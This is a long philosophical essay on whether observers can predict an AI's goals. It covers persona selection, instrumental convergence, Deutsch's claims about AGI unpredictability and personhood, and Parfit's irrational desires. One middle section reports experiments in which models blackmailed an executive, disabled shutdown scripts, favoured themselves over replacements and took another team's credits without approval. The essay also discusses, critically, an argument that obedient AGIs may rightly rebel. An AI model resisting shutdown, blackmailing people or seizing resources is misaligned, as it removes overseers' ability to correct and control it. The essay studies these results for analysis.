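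*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that the worry about alien drives is serious, but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability. This is mainly because engineers don't need to give an AI long-term consequentialist motives, meaning motives to bring about particular results in the distant future. For example, an accountant with a strange passion for stamps is a danger to his employer only if he is willing to scheme for years to get them. If this is right, an observer may still misjudge some of an AI's goals, but those mistakes will do less harm.

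Natural selection is also an imperfect comparison because nobody supervised it. Dog breeders who wanted friendly dogs bred from the friendliest in each litter and mostly got what they wanted. Engineers can likewise test a model and retrain it when they find behaviour they dislike. They can only correct behaviour they can see, so the designers' intentions are a better guide to what a model will do in familiar situations than in new ones.

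### Predicting goals from a human template

If engineers made a machine by copying a particular person's brain in detail, the machine might inherit that person's goals. To predict those goals, an observer would need to know whose brain was copied, what that person wanted and how faithful the copy was. Bostrom warns that the copying, or later improvements to the machine, could easily corrupt the goals.

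Nobody has made such a copy of a human brain, but language models are loosely based on humans because they learn from human text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes, such as traits, values and style. A woman may write stiffly to her bank and warmly to her sister and still have the same persona. A model that can infer what sort of person is writing can better predict what comes next, so learning to predict text may teach it to simulate many kinds of people.

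Sam Marks and colleagues built on this idea in 2026 with the persona selection model. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, a language model first learns to simulate many humans, fictional characters and other agents. Further training then selects and refines one of these, the assistant that users talk to. *Story Imprinting* reports an experiment that fits this account. When models were trained further on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits and behaviour could transfer to the assistant, even though the stories gave no direct evidence about what the assistant was like.

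Even if models take after people, this narrows down their goals less than it seems to. Armstrong's list of human types includes religious saints, firefighters, serial killers and "instinctive accountants", so an observer would need to know which people a model takes after to predict its goals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the possibility that the assistant is pieced together from fragments of many speakers, in which case it might have values that nobody intended, in a combination that no single person holds.

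There is also evidence that models can pick up a character's manner from stories without learning to choose goals as people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared models with human participants in a task where learners pick their own goals, and found that they chose differently. Telling the models to act as human participants did little to make their choices more human. In a second, quite different task, most models again differed from people, though Gemini 2.5 Pro showed biases similar to theirs.

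### Predicting goals that most agents would share

Bostrom's remaining method of prediction requires the least knowledge of the agent. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so an agent that can see this is likely to want them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose final goal is to count grains of sand can't count them once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

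Modest goals don't necessarily remove these reasons. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check that there are 32, if checking doesn't require giving up anything it cares about. But the reasons depend on circumstances. The larva of a sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a rock to settle on, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. To predict that an agent will seek these things, an observer therefore has to know something about its situation, that its goal extends into the future, and that it is intelligent enough to see what would help. Even then, he can't predict how it will seek them.

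The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument about survival in three steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent would be more likely to achieve its goal if it preserved itself.
2. So agents with those goals are likely to try to preserve themselves.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects that step 2 doesn't follow, because an agent may have several goals. A household robot may want both to finish the ironing and to respect its owner's wishes. Staying on would help it finish the ironing, but if the owner tells it to switch off, its choice depends on which goal matters more to it. So even here the observer needs to know a good deal about the agent's final goals, or at least that none of them would outweigh its reason to survive.

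### Tests of self-preservation

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in June 2025. The test gave 16 models from several companies a normal business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

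A model trained on many thrillers might recognise a familiar plot when its emails reveal both a machine about to be shut down and a guilty secret, and continue the story. Claude attempted blackmail much more often when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real, which counts somewhat against this explanation, although a character in a thriller also treats the plot as real. Chin reports that Anthropic later cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training Claude on examples of safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and that newer Claude models score at or near zero. Nothing in that result suggests that the models became worse at seeing how blackmail would help them, so the training more likely changed what they were willing to do.

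Thorstad describes a simpler experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad reports that the most emphatic wording brought Grok 4's rate down to 2%, but Chin puts it at about 90% under strengthened instructions, so it isn't clear how well instructions work on that model.

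Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same set-up and traced its resistance to shutdown to a misguided attempt to finish the maths problems. The resistance stopped once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. According to Thorstad, three leading models also stopped resisting when the researchers told them that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive. However, Chin reports that Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again.

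DeepMind's finding is evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, but instrumental convergence doesn't require such a drive. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its math problems is doing roughly what Bostrom predicted. The models stopped resisting when clearer instructions required them to allow shutdown, which also supports Thorstad's point.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models for inconsistency, using 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace its current AI system with one that scores slightly better. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model favoured itself both times, for example by arguing that switching was too risky when it was the current system and that the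 risk was trivial when it was the replacement.

The rates at which models favoured themselves ran from 3.5% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and most models exceeded 40%. These rates weren't simply related to ability. GPT-5.2 had the best score of the 23 models on a test of hard science questions and favoured itself in 61.3% of scenarios, while Mistral Nemo had one of the worst scores and did so in 76.9%. Letting a model reason for longer reduced the bias. The rate for Qwen3-8B, a small model, fell from 85.6% without reasoning to 41.6% with it.

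These numbers may measure role-play as much as self-preservation, because the models may have understood their assigned role as a side to argue for. A barrister who argued for a landlord one day and a tenant the next would also get a very high score, but that would not be evidence of self-preservation.

Some models also protect other models. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into this "peer preservation". The behavior might reflect patterns learned from human data, such as the instinct to protect loved ones or even strangers. If so, inheritance explains it better than convergence does, because keeping another model running doesn't obviously help a model finish its own task.

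Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of dangerous properties in models released up to mid-2025. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning there is evidence for it, but with serious weaknesses. The rating isn't an estimate of how likely self-preservation is. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting models to behave the same way outside the test.

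Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to reduce the role-play problem by using ordinary office work with no villains or death threats. In one task, a model must keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can cut usage and request an extension, or take another team's credits without approval. In another, it can disable the controls that are about to shut down its machine. Ten models each did seven such tasks in eight versions, three times per version, for a total of 1,680 runs.

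The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. When the researchers blocked the official route, the number rose from 4 to 37 out of 210. Models took a permitted shortcut less often when the researchers made it useless. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. The models responded to whether the shortcut would work, as instrumental convergence predicts, although some shortcuts had little to do with survival or resources. Only 11 transcripts showed clear signs that the model suspected a test, but a model may suspect one without mentioning it.

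Models also behaved differently from one another in the same situation. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported that it was still short of credits and left the task unfinished.

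## Whether a thinking machine would be as unpredictable as a person

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) considered a version of this remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines often surprised him. For example, he would hastily assume that the voltage was the same in two parts of a circuit, then find from the experiment that he was wrong.

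A critic might say that machines surprised Turing only because he was careless. Turing thought such critics assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. But a beginner can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still not know who will win from a given position. Similarly, a programmer can know every line of a program without knowing what it will do.

Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that used 1,000 units of storage. When someone gave it a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried. Like the die-roller, the program was unpredictable without being intelligent, but anyone with a copy could have found the answer by running it.

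*What got lost in translation*, a University of Birmingham article, calls it peculiar that Turing turned a remark about originating things into one about surprising him. The criticism is fair, because surprise depends partly on what the observer knows, so a machine can surprise someone without originating anything.

Turing came closer to Lovelace's point when he discussed machines that learn. An ordinary machine responds to an idea someone puts into it and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. But in a large enough atomic pile, a single neutron can set off a reaction that keeps growing. Turing thought a few human minds resemble the pile, because one idea can lead them to a whole theory, and he asked whether anyone could build a machine like that. He suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it.

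### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch thinks that a machine of this kind would be unpredictable for a deeper reason than Turing's number program was. In outline, his argument is:

1. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations.
2. Nobody can foresee a new explanation before someone has created it.
3. Aims are ideas, and a thinker creates, criticises and revises them just as it does its other ideas.
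4. So nobody can work out from an AGI's starting state everything that it will come to think or want.

Deutsch's argument begins with how people learn from one another. A boy watching his father make a fire sees him cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling. To copy this, the boy has to guess what each action is for. Most of his first guesses will be wrong, so he also needs a way to find his mistakes. Deutsch follows the philosopher of science Karl Popper in thinking that all new knowledge comes from guesses and criticism. A method that only adjusts the odds on existing guesses can't produce a new one.

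Deutsch doesn't think animals have this ability. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him about a cat that opens a door by jumping onto the handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. Deutsch replied that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest has never seen that pattern of trees before either, but its genes give it a program good enough to cope with new surroundings, and another wolf in the same circumstances would do the same thing. The wolf would have some general intelligence by Legg and Hutter's measure, which is based on success in many environments, but none by Deutsch's standard.

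The second step comes from Popper, who attacked the belief that scientific laws let us predict the course of history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines his argument that we can't predict history because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it, and we can't predict that growth by scientific methods. Popper's reason for thinking the growth of knowledge unpredictable was that anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Deutsch applied the same reasoning to machines in an interview, TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022). He said that nobody can specify an AGI's behaviour beforehand, because anyone who could would already have the answers they wanted from it.

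For the third step, Deutsch contrasts an AGI with a chess program. A chess program has to find a path to checkmate, or failing that a draw, among too many possible continuations to search them all. He writes that every improvement since Turing designed the first one in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to promising moves. The program's goal has stayed the same, but an AGI has to be able to look for better goals, which Deutsch describes as "ideas like any others". It could therefore decide not to win at chess, or refuse to reveal that it can play.

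An AGI that can refuse is also hard to test. Deutsch imagines a school that teaches disobedience as a compulsory subject and tests it at the end of term. A pupil who skips the test may have learned the subject well. If Deutsch is right, a machine that fails a test may not have wanted to pass.

Deutsch assumes that an AGI's program is deterministic, so that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same behaviour, and its unpredictability does not come from chance. If an AGI used a random-number generator, engineers could replace the generator with a program whose numbers only look random, and he thinks the machine would still be an AGI. A chess program may also be hard to predict without running it, but an engineer could prove that it will never paint. Deutsch thinks that, without running an AGI, no one could prove from its starting state what it will never think.

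Like Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument about certainty, this rules out proof but still allows confident predictions, for example that a seventy-year-old vicar will never rob a bank.

### What people would owe such a machine

Deutsch draws moral conclusions from the same account of thinking. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that the ability to create explanations makes humans people, and that AGIs would be people too because they would have the same ability. In his view, denying such a machine personhood because it contains too little carbon would be a form of racism.

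He also thinks that people and AGIs could understand the same things. Any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs if it has enough time and memory, and he counts the human brain as such a computer. People could use the same technology as the machines to make up for differences in speed and memory. He therefore rejects the fear that AGIs would be as far beyond us as we are beyond insects.

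If an AGI is a person, its makers have to raise it instead of programming it, and changing its mind is a matter of education or debate. Deutsch writes that constant external rewards and punishments would be poison to such a mind, as they are to creative thought in humans. Building an AGI that couldn't help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child without the mental capacity to choose his own path. Forcing an AGI to obey would be slavery, which it would have a right to rebel against, and sooner or later some AGIs would rebel.

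Deutsch's remedy is to give AGIs full human rights and make them members of the same culture as humans. He expects some AGIs to become criminals, as some humans do, and suggests courts could fine them, which would leave them less hardware to run on. An AGI couldn't escape punishment by copying itself, because it would have to share its possessions with the copies.

These conclusions depend on whether the machine is a person, which is a separate question from whether anyone can predict it. A loyal friend may be very predictable and is still a person. Switching off Turing's number program did not wrong it, even though its behavior was unpredictable.

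The comparison with raising a child also assumes part of what Deutsch needs to show. A child would normally grow up able to choose among many lives, so parents who prevented this would take that ability from him. Engineers who built a machine with one permanent aim would do the same only if the machine would otherwise have been able to choose. Deutsch would say that anything able to create explanations has that ability, or had it until somebody crippled it. The main question about his third step is whether this is true.

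### His recent statements

In the 2022 interview, Deutsch described AI and AGI as almost opposites. He said an AI has to be obedient, whereas humans, especially creative ones, are "fundamentally disobedient". He also said an AI could not behave morally, but could only carry out other people's moral judgements, rather as a trained dog follows rules.

SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports a conversation between Deutsch and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes Altman as saying the model could also explain "why it decided to work on that". Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general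 intelligence.

Windows Central objects that a machine might solve this problem without being good at much else. That would matter for a definition based on a broad range of abilities, but it matters less for Deutsch, who is looking for evidence that the machine can create explanations and choose its own problems. According to The Decoder, he says we know people are general intelligences by telling their story, and that their history of choosing what matters to them sets them apart.

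The model's story would need checking, though, because it could give a fluent account of how quantum gravity had always fascinated it even if a physicist at OpenAI had typed a request for the theory. Better evidence would be a record showing that nobody had asked for the theory and that the model had turned down easier problems to work on it. Even then, the model might have chosen quantum gravity only as a means to a final goal it had not chosen, such as pleasing its makers.

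### Can anyone foresee a new idea?

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim about future knowledge is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows it now, but this doesn't show that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who announces that his students won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor hasn't shown that the exam contains any questions his students can't answer.

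The objection is right about the logic but does little to weaken Deutsch's argument. His argument requires only that people will probably keep making unexpected discoveries, which the article accepts.

People can foresee some discoveries without knowing the details. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Similarly, an observer might correctly predict that an AGI working on batteries will find a cheaper material within five years, without knowing what that material will be.

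Popper admitted that his short argument wasn't a logical proof. He meant his longer one to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. This leaves open whether one mind can predict another. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay on free will and physics, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) points out that limits on self-prediction don't stop Alice from predicting Bob if she has slightly more computing power than he does and can find out enough about him.

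A maths teacher is in Alice's position when she gives a bright pupil a problem and can predict which proof, new to him but known to her, he will have found by Friday. Deutsch could reply that she can do this only because somebody has already discovered the proof, and that anyone who foresaw an AGI's full solution to an unsolved problem would have solved it before the AGI did. This seems right, and it means that an AGI's ideas would be hardest to predict where people most wanted its help.

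### New ideas in the service of an old aim

People may be able to predict what an agent is trying to do even if nobody can predict its ideas. Suppose a chemist has spent twenty years looking for a malaria vaccine. Her colleagues can't tell what she will think of next month, but they can be fairly sure it will be about malaria. Similarly, a passenger can predict where a driver will end up without predicting each turn, and a chess spectator can predict who will win without predicting the moves.

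Deutsch answers that aims are ideas too, so they are as open to revision as the chemist's theories. The chemist might discover that mosquito nets save more lives than any vaccine could, and work on those instead. But she would only have changed her means. Her colleagues would still have been right that she wanted to save people from malaria, even though they were wrong about the vaccine. Aims would be as unpredictable as ideas only if thinkers also revised their final goals, and the chemist's change of plan is no evidence that they do.

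A machine might therefore create explanations without choosing its final goal. For example, a machine whose final goal is to make as much aspirin as possible could propose theories about chemistry, test them and keep the best. It would criticise each theory by asking whether the theory fits the evidence and explains it better than rival theories do. It could answer both questions without asking whether the world needs so much aspirin.

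Deutsch replies that a machine that can explain anything can explain itself, so it could work out that it wants to make aspirin because some engineers once rewarded it for that. It could then ask whether they had a good reason. Its makers could try to prevent such thoughts, but he argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas a thinker will need. Blocking some ideas would make the machine worse at solving problems, perhaps including problems about aspirin. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig also expects a fully autonomous machine to choose its own goals.

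The reply makes it likely that the machine could think about its goal, but the machine might conclude that its wish for aspirin was an accident of its training and still want it. When a chemical theory fails a test, the chemist has a reason to drop it that doesn't depend on what she wants. It is less clear what test a final goal could fail if the machine had no other goal to judge it by.

Human beings, the only creators of explanations that Deutsch recognises so far, have desires they did not choose but can sometimes overrule. Nobody chose to feel thirst or dislike pain, and few parents reasoned their way into loving their children. Yet some people go on hunger strike or take vows of celibacy, and Deutsch stresses that people can understand that obeying their inborn instincts may be morally wrong. When people overrule a strong inborn desire, though, they usually do so for the sake of something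 else they care about, and the desire often remains.

Deutsch's own account of prehistory also counts against treating creative minds as unpredictable in practice. He thinks our ancestors could create explanations hundreds of thousands of years ago, yet progress was so slow that in a typical generation nobody invented anything. He thinks this was because their cultures trained children so harshly that as adults they couldn't even consider doing things differently, and everyone had the same aim of avoiding punishment and getting rewards. If he is right, an observer could have predicted the aims of nearly every adult on Earth for thousands of generations, even though all of them were born able to think.

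Deutsch would answer that this result took relentless cruelty to produce and was a crippled form of thought. That may be so, but then his argument is about what a thinker is capable of. An observer has to know how a particular thinker was brought up to know what it will do. Deutsch himself predicts behaviour from upbringing when he says there is no reason to suppose that an AGI raised among decent citizens would generally choose to be an enemy of civilisation. He can't consistently offer this reassurance and also hold that an AGI's aims are wholly unforeseeable.

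He also argues that a machine with a single obsession would be less of a threat than people fear. He says that the more narrowly someone restricts a person's creativity, the worse that person becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is again the long stagnation of prehistory. But the people in his account were forbidden to try anything new, whereas the aspirin machine would be free to try anything that might produce more aspirin. Some mathematicians have also been very inventive while thinking about little but one theorem for years.

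Evidence from present-day AI systems can't easily settle the dispute. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay that draws on Deutsch, says that language models only remix what is in their training text and don't create explanations. Someone who holds this view can dismiss any model with a stable goal as not yet an AGI. Deutsch's definition allows the same response, because he says a program lacking even one characteristic mental ability of people wouldn't qualify as an AGI.

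### Running the program in advance

Deutsch says that nobody can prove what an AGI will never think "short of running it". That exception is useless for a human being, because a bank can't copy a prospective cashier, leave the copy alone with the money for a year, and then decide whether to hire the original. It could do something close to this with a program.

Deutsch assumes that an AGI's program is deterministic, which would make the AGI in one respect easier to predict than any person. Engineers could save its complete state, including its memories, start a copy from that state, give the copy a task and watch what it does. If the original later received exactly the same inputs, it would do exactly what the copy did. The engineers could also restore the saved state and try a different task, and the machine would have no memory of the first trial.

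Aaronson goes further and argues that a perfect predictor of a person would be no different in practice from a second copy of that person. It would respond to every situation as the person would, so no observation could distinguish the two. He adds that even a program able to pass for human in conversation would again seem "crude and automaton-like" to someone who could read, trace and copy its code.

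Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether anyone could copy a human brain well enough to predict its behavior. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, no device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If tiny quantum details in the brain affect people's choices, a scanner might be unable to collect them without destroying the brain. Ordinary chance wouldn't be enough to make people free in the sense that interests him. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the exact odds, and he doesn't think that makes the atom free. He has in mind the kind of unpredictability economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, where there is no agreed way to calculate the odds.

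Aaronson says he remains sceptical of this picture of the brain. But even if it is wrong, people still differ from software today because a person, unlike a file, can't be copied.

#### What a trial run can show

A trial run can show what an AGI does in one specific situation. Engineers can also repeat the trial with variations, which is probably more useful. If they put copies of an AGI in 1,000 different situations where it could steal, and no copy steals, they can calculate how often it might still steal in situations of that kind. If the unknown rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no thefts in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once *p* is above about 0.3%, so the engineers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that.

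No employer knows this much about a job applicant. Still, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 thefts in a million such situations, and a popular system could easily encounter a million of them. The calculation also applies only to situations drawn from the same mixture as the trials.

#### What it cannot show

The engineers have to give the copy the same inputs that the original will receive, but they usually don't know what those inputs will be. To find out how an AGI would run a shop next month, they have to invent the customers. The real ones will ask for different things, and some will react to what the machine does, which changes what it sees next. Two deterministic machines can start identical and behave quite differently after a week of different conversations. In this respect the AGI resembles Turing's number program, whose answers to the numbers someone had tried didn't help anyone predict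 its answers to the rest.

A prediction can also fail because the agent hears about it. If the engineers tell the original that its copy chose the left-hand door, it has an input that the copy never had, and it may choose the right-hand door out of contrariness. Aaronson thinks people make too much of this, because Alice can write down what Bob will do, seal it in an envelope and let him open it after he has acted. If she could do this reliably, Aaronson thinks, it would probably change how Bob saw himself just as much as if he had known her predictions in advance.

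Running a copy of the AGI doesn't refute Popper either. If the engineers want to know which theory of gravity the AGI will arrive at, they can run the copy until it arrives at one. But they can then predict the original's discovery only because the copy has already made it.

A month-long trial does not prove what the machine will think in its fortieth year. To find that out, the engineers would have to run a copy of it through forty years of experience, perhaps on a faster computer, and give it a believable world throughout.

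If Deutsch is right that an AGI is a person, repeated trials also raise a moral problem. A thousand trials would create a thousand people, each of whom would presumably cease to exist when the engineers reset the machine. In his 2012 essay, he asks whether deleting one of several identical copies would be murder or a minor assault, and whether each copy should have a vote, but he doesn't answer either question.

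Aaronson opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. On this view, deleting the last copy of an emulated brain should count as murder, but deleting one of several copies is at worst like damaging property. The comparison to property seems reasonable for a copy that has only just started. But a copy that has spent a month running a shop has memories that exist nowhere else, so deleting it causes the kind of irreversible loss that Aaronson opposes.

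### How unpredictable are people?

Deutsch expects an AGI to be as unpredictable as people are, so it matters how unpredictable people are. Aaronson notes that people must be somewhat predictable, or salespeople and demagogues would have nothing to exploit, and nobody could talk about a person's character. He wants to know how much better than chance a prediction is, how far ahead it reaches, and whether it is better than one his grandmother could make.

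One experiment Aaronson discusses, by Soon and colleagues, used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press. The predictions came at least four seconds before the press and were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Aaronson once got better results without a scanner. He wrote a program that tried to guess the next key as people typed G and H in any order they liked. It based each guess only on which key had usually followed the same short sequence earlier, and it was regularly right about 70% of the time. People are bad at being random, so a program like this could win money from Ann at matching pennies if she made up her choices instead of tossing the coin.

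Daily movements are much more regular. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, the physicist Chaoming Song and colleagues (2010) studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people. From the order in each person's sequence of locations, they calculated that the best possible method could guess where a person would be next 93% of the time on average. The figure was much the same for people who travelled widely and people who stayed near home. It is an upper limit, not the accuracy of an actual forecast. The next location was also easier to guess because the records placed people only to the nearest phone mast, and most people spend most hours at home or at work.

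Life outcomes are far harder to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families would be doing when the child was fifteen. The teams had thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries scored only about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. They did little better than a simple model that used four pieces of information.

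What happens to people can be hard to predict even when their choices are not. Whether a family loses its home, for example, depends on the landlord, the local job market and whether the car breaks down in a bad month. Someone could know exactly what a mother wanted and how she would respond to each setback, and still be unable to say where she would be living six years later.

Personality is in between. In *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age* (2000), psychologists Roberts and DelVecchio combined 152 studies that had tested the same people more than once. They wanted to know whether people kept their rank within a group, so that the most anxious person was still among the most anxious about seven years later. They measured this with a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank and 0 if the earlier ranking doesn't help predict the later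 one. The correlation rose from about 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at thirty and 0.74 between fifty and seventy. These figures measure only rank, so a whole group could become calmer with age without changing them.

The most direct evidence about choices comes from Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained an existing model further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games and memory tests. Centaur then predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on, and in almost every experiment it did so better than the models psychologists had built for that kind of task. Its predictions were still some way from perfect. The experimenters had also fixed the options beforehand, so participants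 couldn't do what Deutsch thinks matters most, which is to come up with a new one.

None of these studies measures how often people have new ideas or change their final goals, so they don't refute Deutsch. They do show that someone who can think of anything can still keep a regular weekly schedule and have much the same temperament at sixty as at fifty-three. If an AGI were only as unpredictable as a person, an acquaintance could predict a good deal of what it did.

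But much of what makes people predictable has little to do with their intelligence. Song's phone users went home at night because they had to sleep, and went to work because they had rent to pay. An AGI wouldn't need to sleep and might have no home. Someone meeting one for the first time couldn't use these human habits to predict it, and would have to learn its habits by watching it or running a copy.

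## Whether general intelligence makes an agent's goals reasonable

People predict what strangers will do partly by assuming that nobody wants anything too absurd. A dentist's receptionist can assume that a new patient would prefer the less painful treatment. Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, would surprise her by choosing a more painful treatment on a Tuesday over a less painful one on another day.

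Parfit described the man so that ignorance could not explain his choice. The man knows that an operation on Tuesday would hurt far more than one on Wednesday, and that he would be the one in pain. He also knows that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar that people made up. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone else would. He will want to cancel that morning, so he would need to plan well on Monday, ideally by finding a surgeon who doesn't allow cancellations.

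Parfit concludes that the man is irrational, by which he means open to rational criticism. The man can explain why he prefers agony to a mild pain only by saying that the agony will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit thinks that is no reason. Parfit uses cases like this against Hume's followers, who hold that a desire is unreasonable only if it involves some mistake in a person's beliefs. The man has made no such mistake and still wants something worth avoiding.

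Parfit objects to concern that stops at an arbitrary line. Another of his invented characters gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home but nothing to those a quarter of a mile further away. Parfit doesn't object to desires just for being odd. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and he thinks neither group is making a mistake. He even defends a whim, borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, to smuggle parsley to the moon.

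The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies to her. Street points out that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier self is acting against his Tuesday self, which looks more like a conflict between two people than one person's mistake. If he stays indifferent during Tuesday, he may be like a monk who stays calm on hot coals. He would then suffer less from pain on Tuesdays, so choosing it would be fairly sensible.

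The reply describes a choice in which this calm can't help him. The man can either suffer intensely on Tuesday, after a machine convinces him that it is Wednesday, or suffer moderately on the real Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he can't excuse himself by saying that he won't really suffer. This deals well with Street's second defence, but it relies on our intuition that choosing Tuesday is irrational. Someone who thinks that all reasons come from an agent's own desires can reject that intuition.

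Bostrom doesn't need to settle the matter, because he is asking what such an agent could do, and an agent with no sensitivity to objective reasons could still have a strong influence on the world. Parfit's account is consistent with this, since the man he describes is perfectly skilled at finding the means to a senseless end.

Being able to imagine such a person doesn't show that a machine with human-level general intelligence could be like him. Some philosophers think such a machine would realize that a senseless goal isn't worth pursuing.

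### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about AI use the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the usual warning as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might cause human extinction.

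Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, a superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain that interests us. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, and they take it to include the ability to reflect on one's own goals as well as the ability to solve problems in many kinds of situation. In the premise about goals, the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. Because the meaning changes, the two premises together don't support the argument's conclusion.

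The obvious repair is to use one meaning throughout, and Müller and Cannon try both. Suppose that intelligence means general intelligence in both premises. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could start to wonder what the point was. A mind that outperforms people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same. Anyone who still thinks it could have any goal has to say one of four things:

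- It would be unable to reflect on its goals.
- It would be able to, but wouldn't do it.
- It would reflect on its goals but never revise them.
- It would revise its goals but not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon object that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that an intelligent agent can do so, but not that every one would, and plenty of intelligent people never seriously question what they want.

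If intelligence means only skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, it is hard to explain why an intelligent machine would be dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but has no information about the world beyond the board. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. To work this out, the computer has to consider its situation beyond the chessboard. An adult playing a small child does something similar when she sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and lets the child win.

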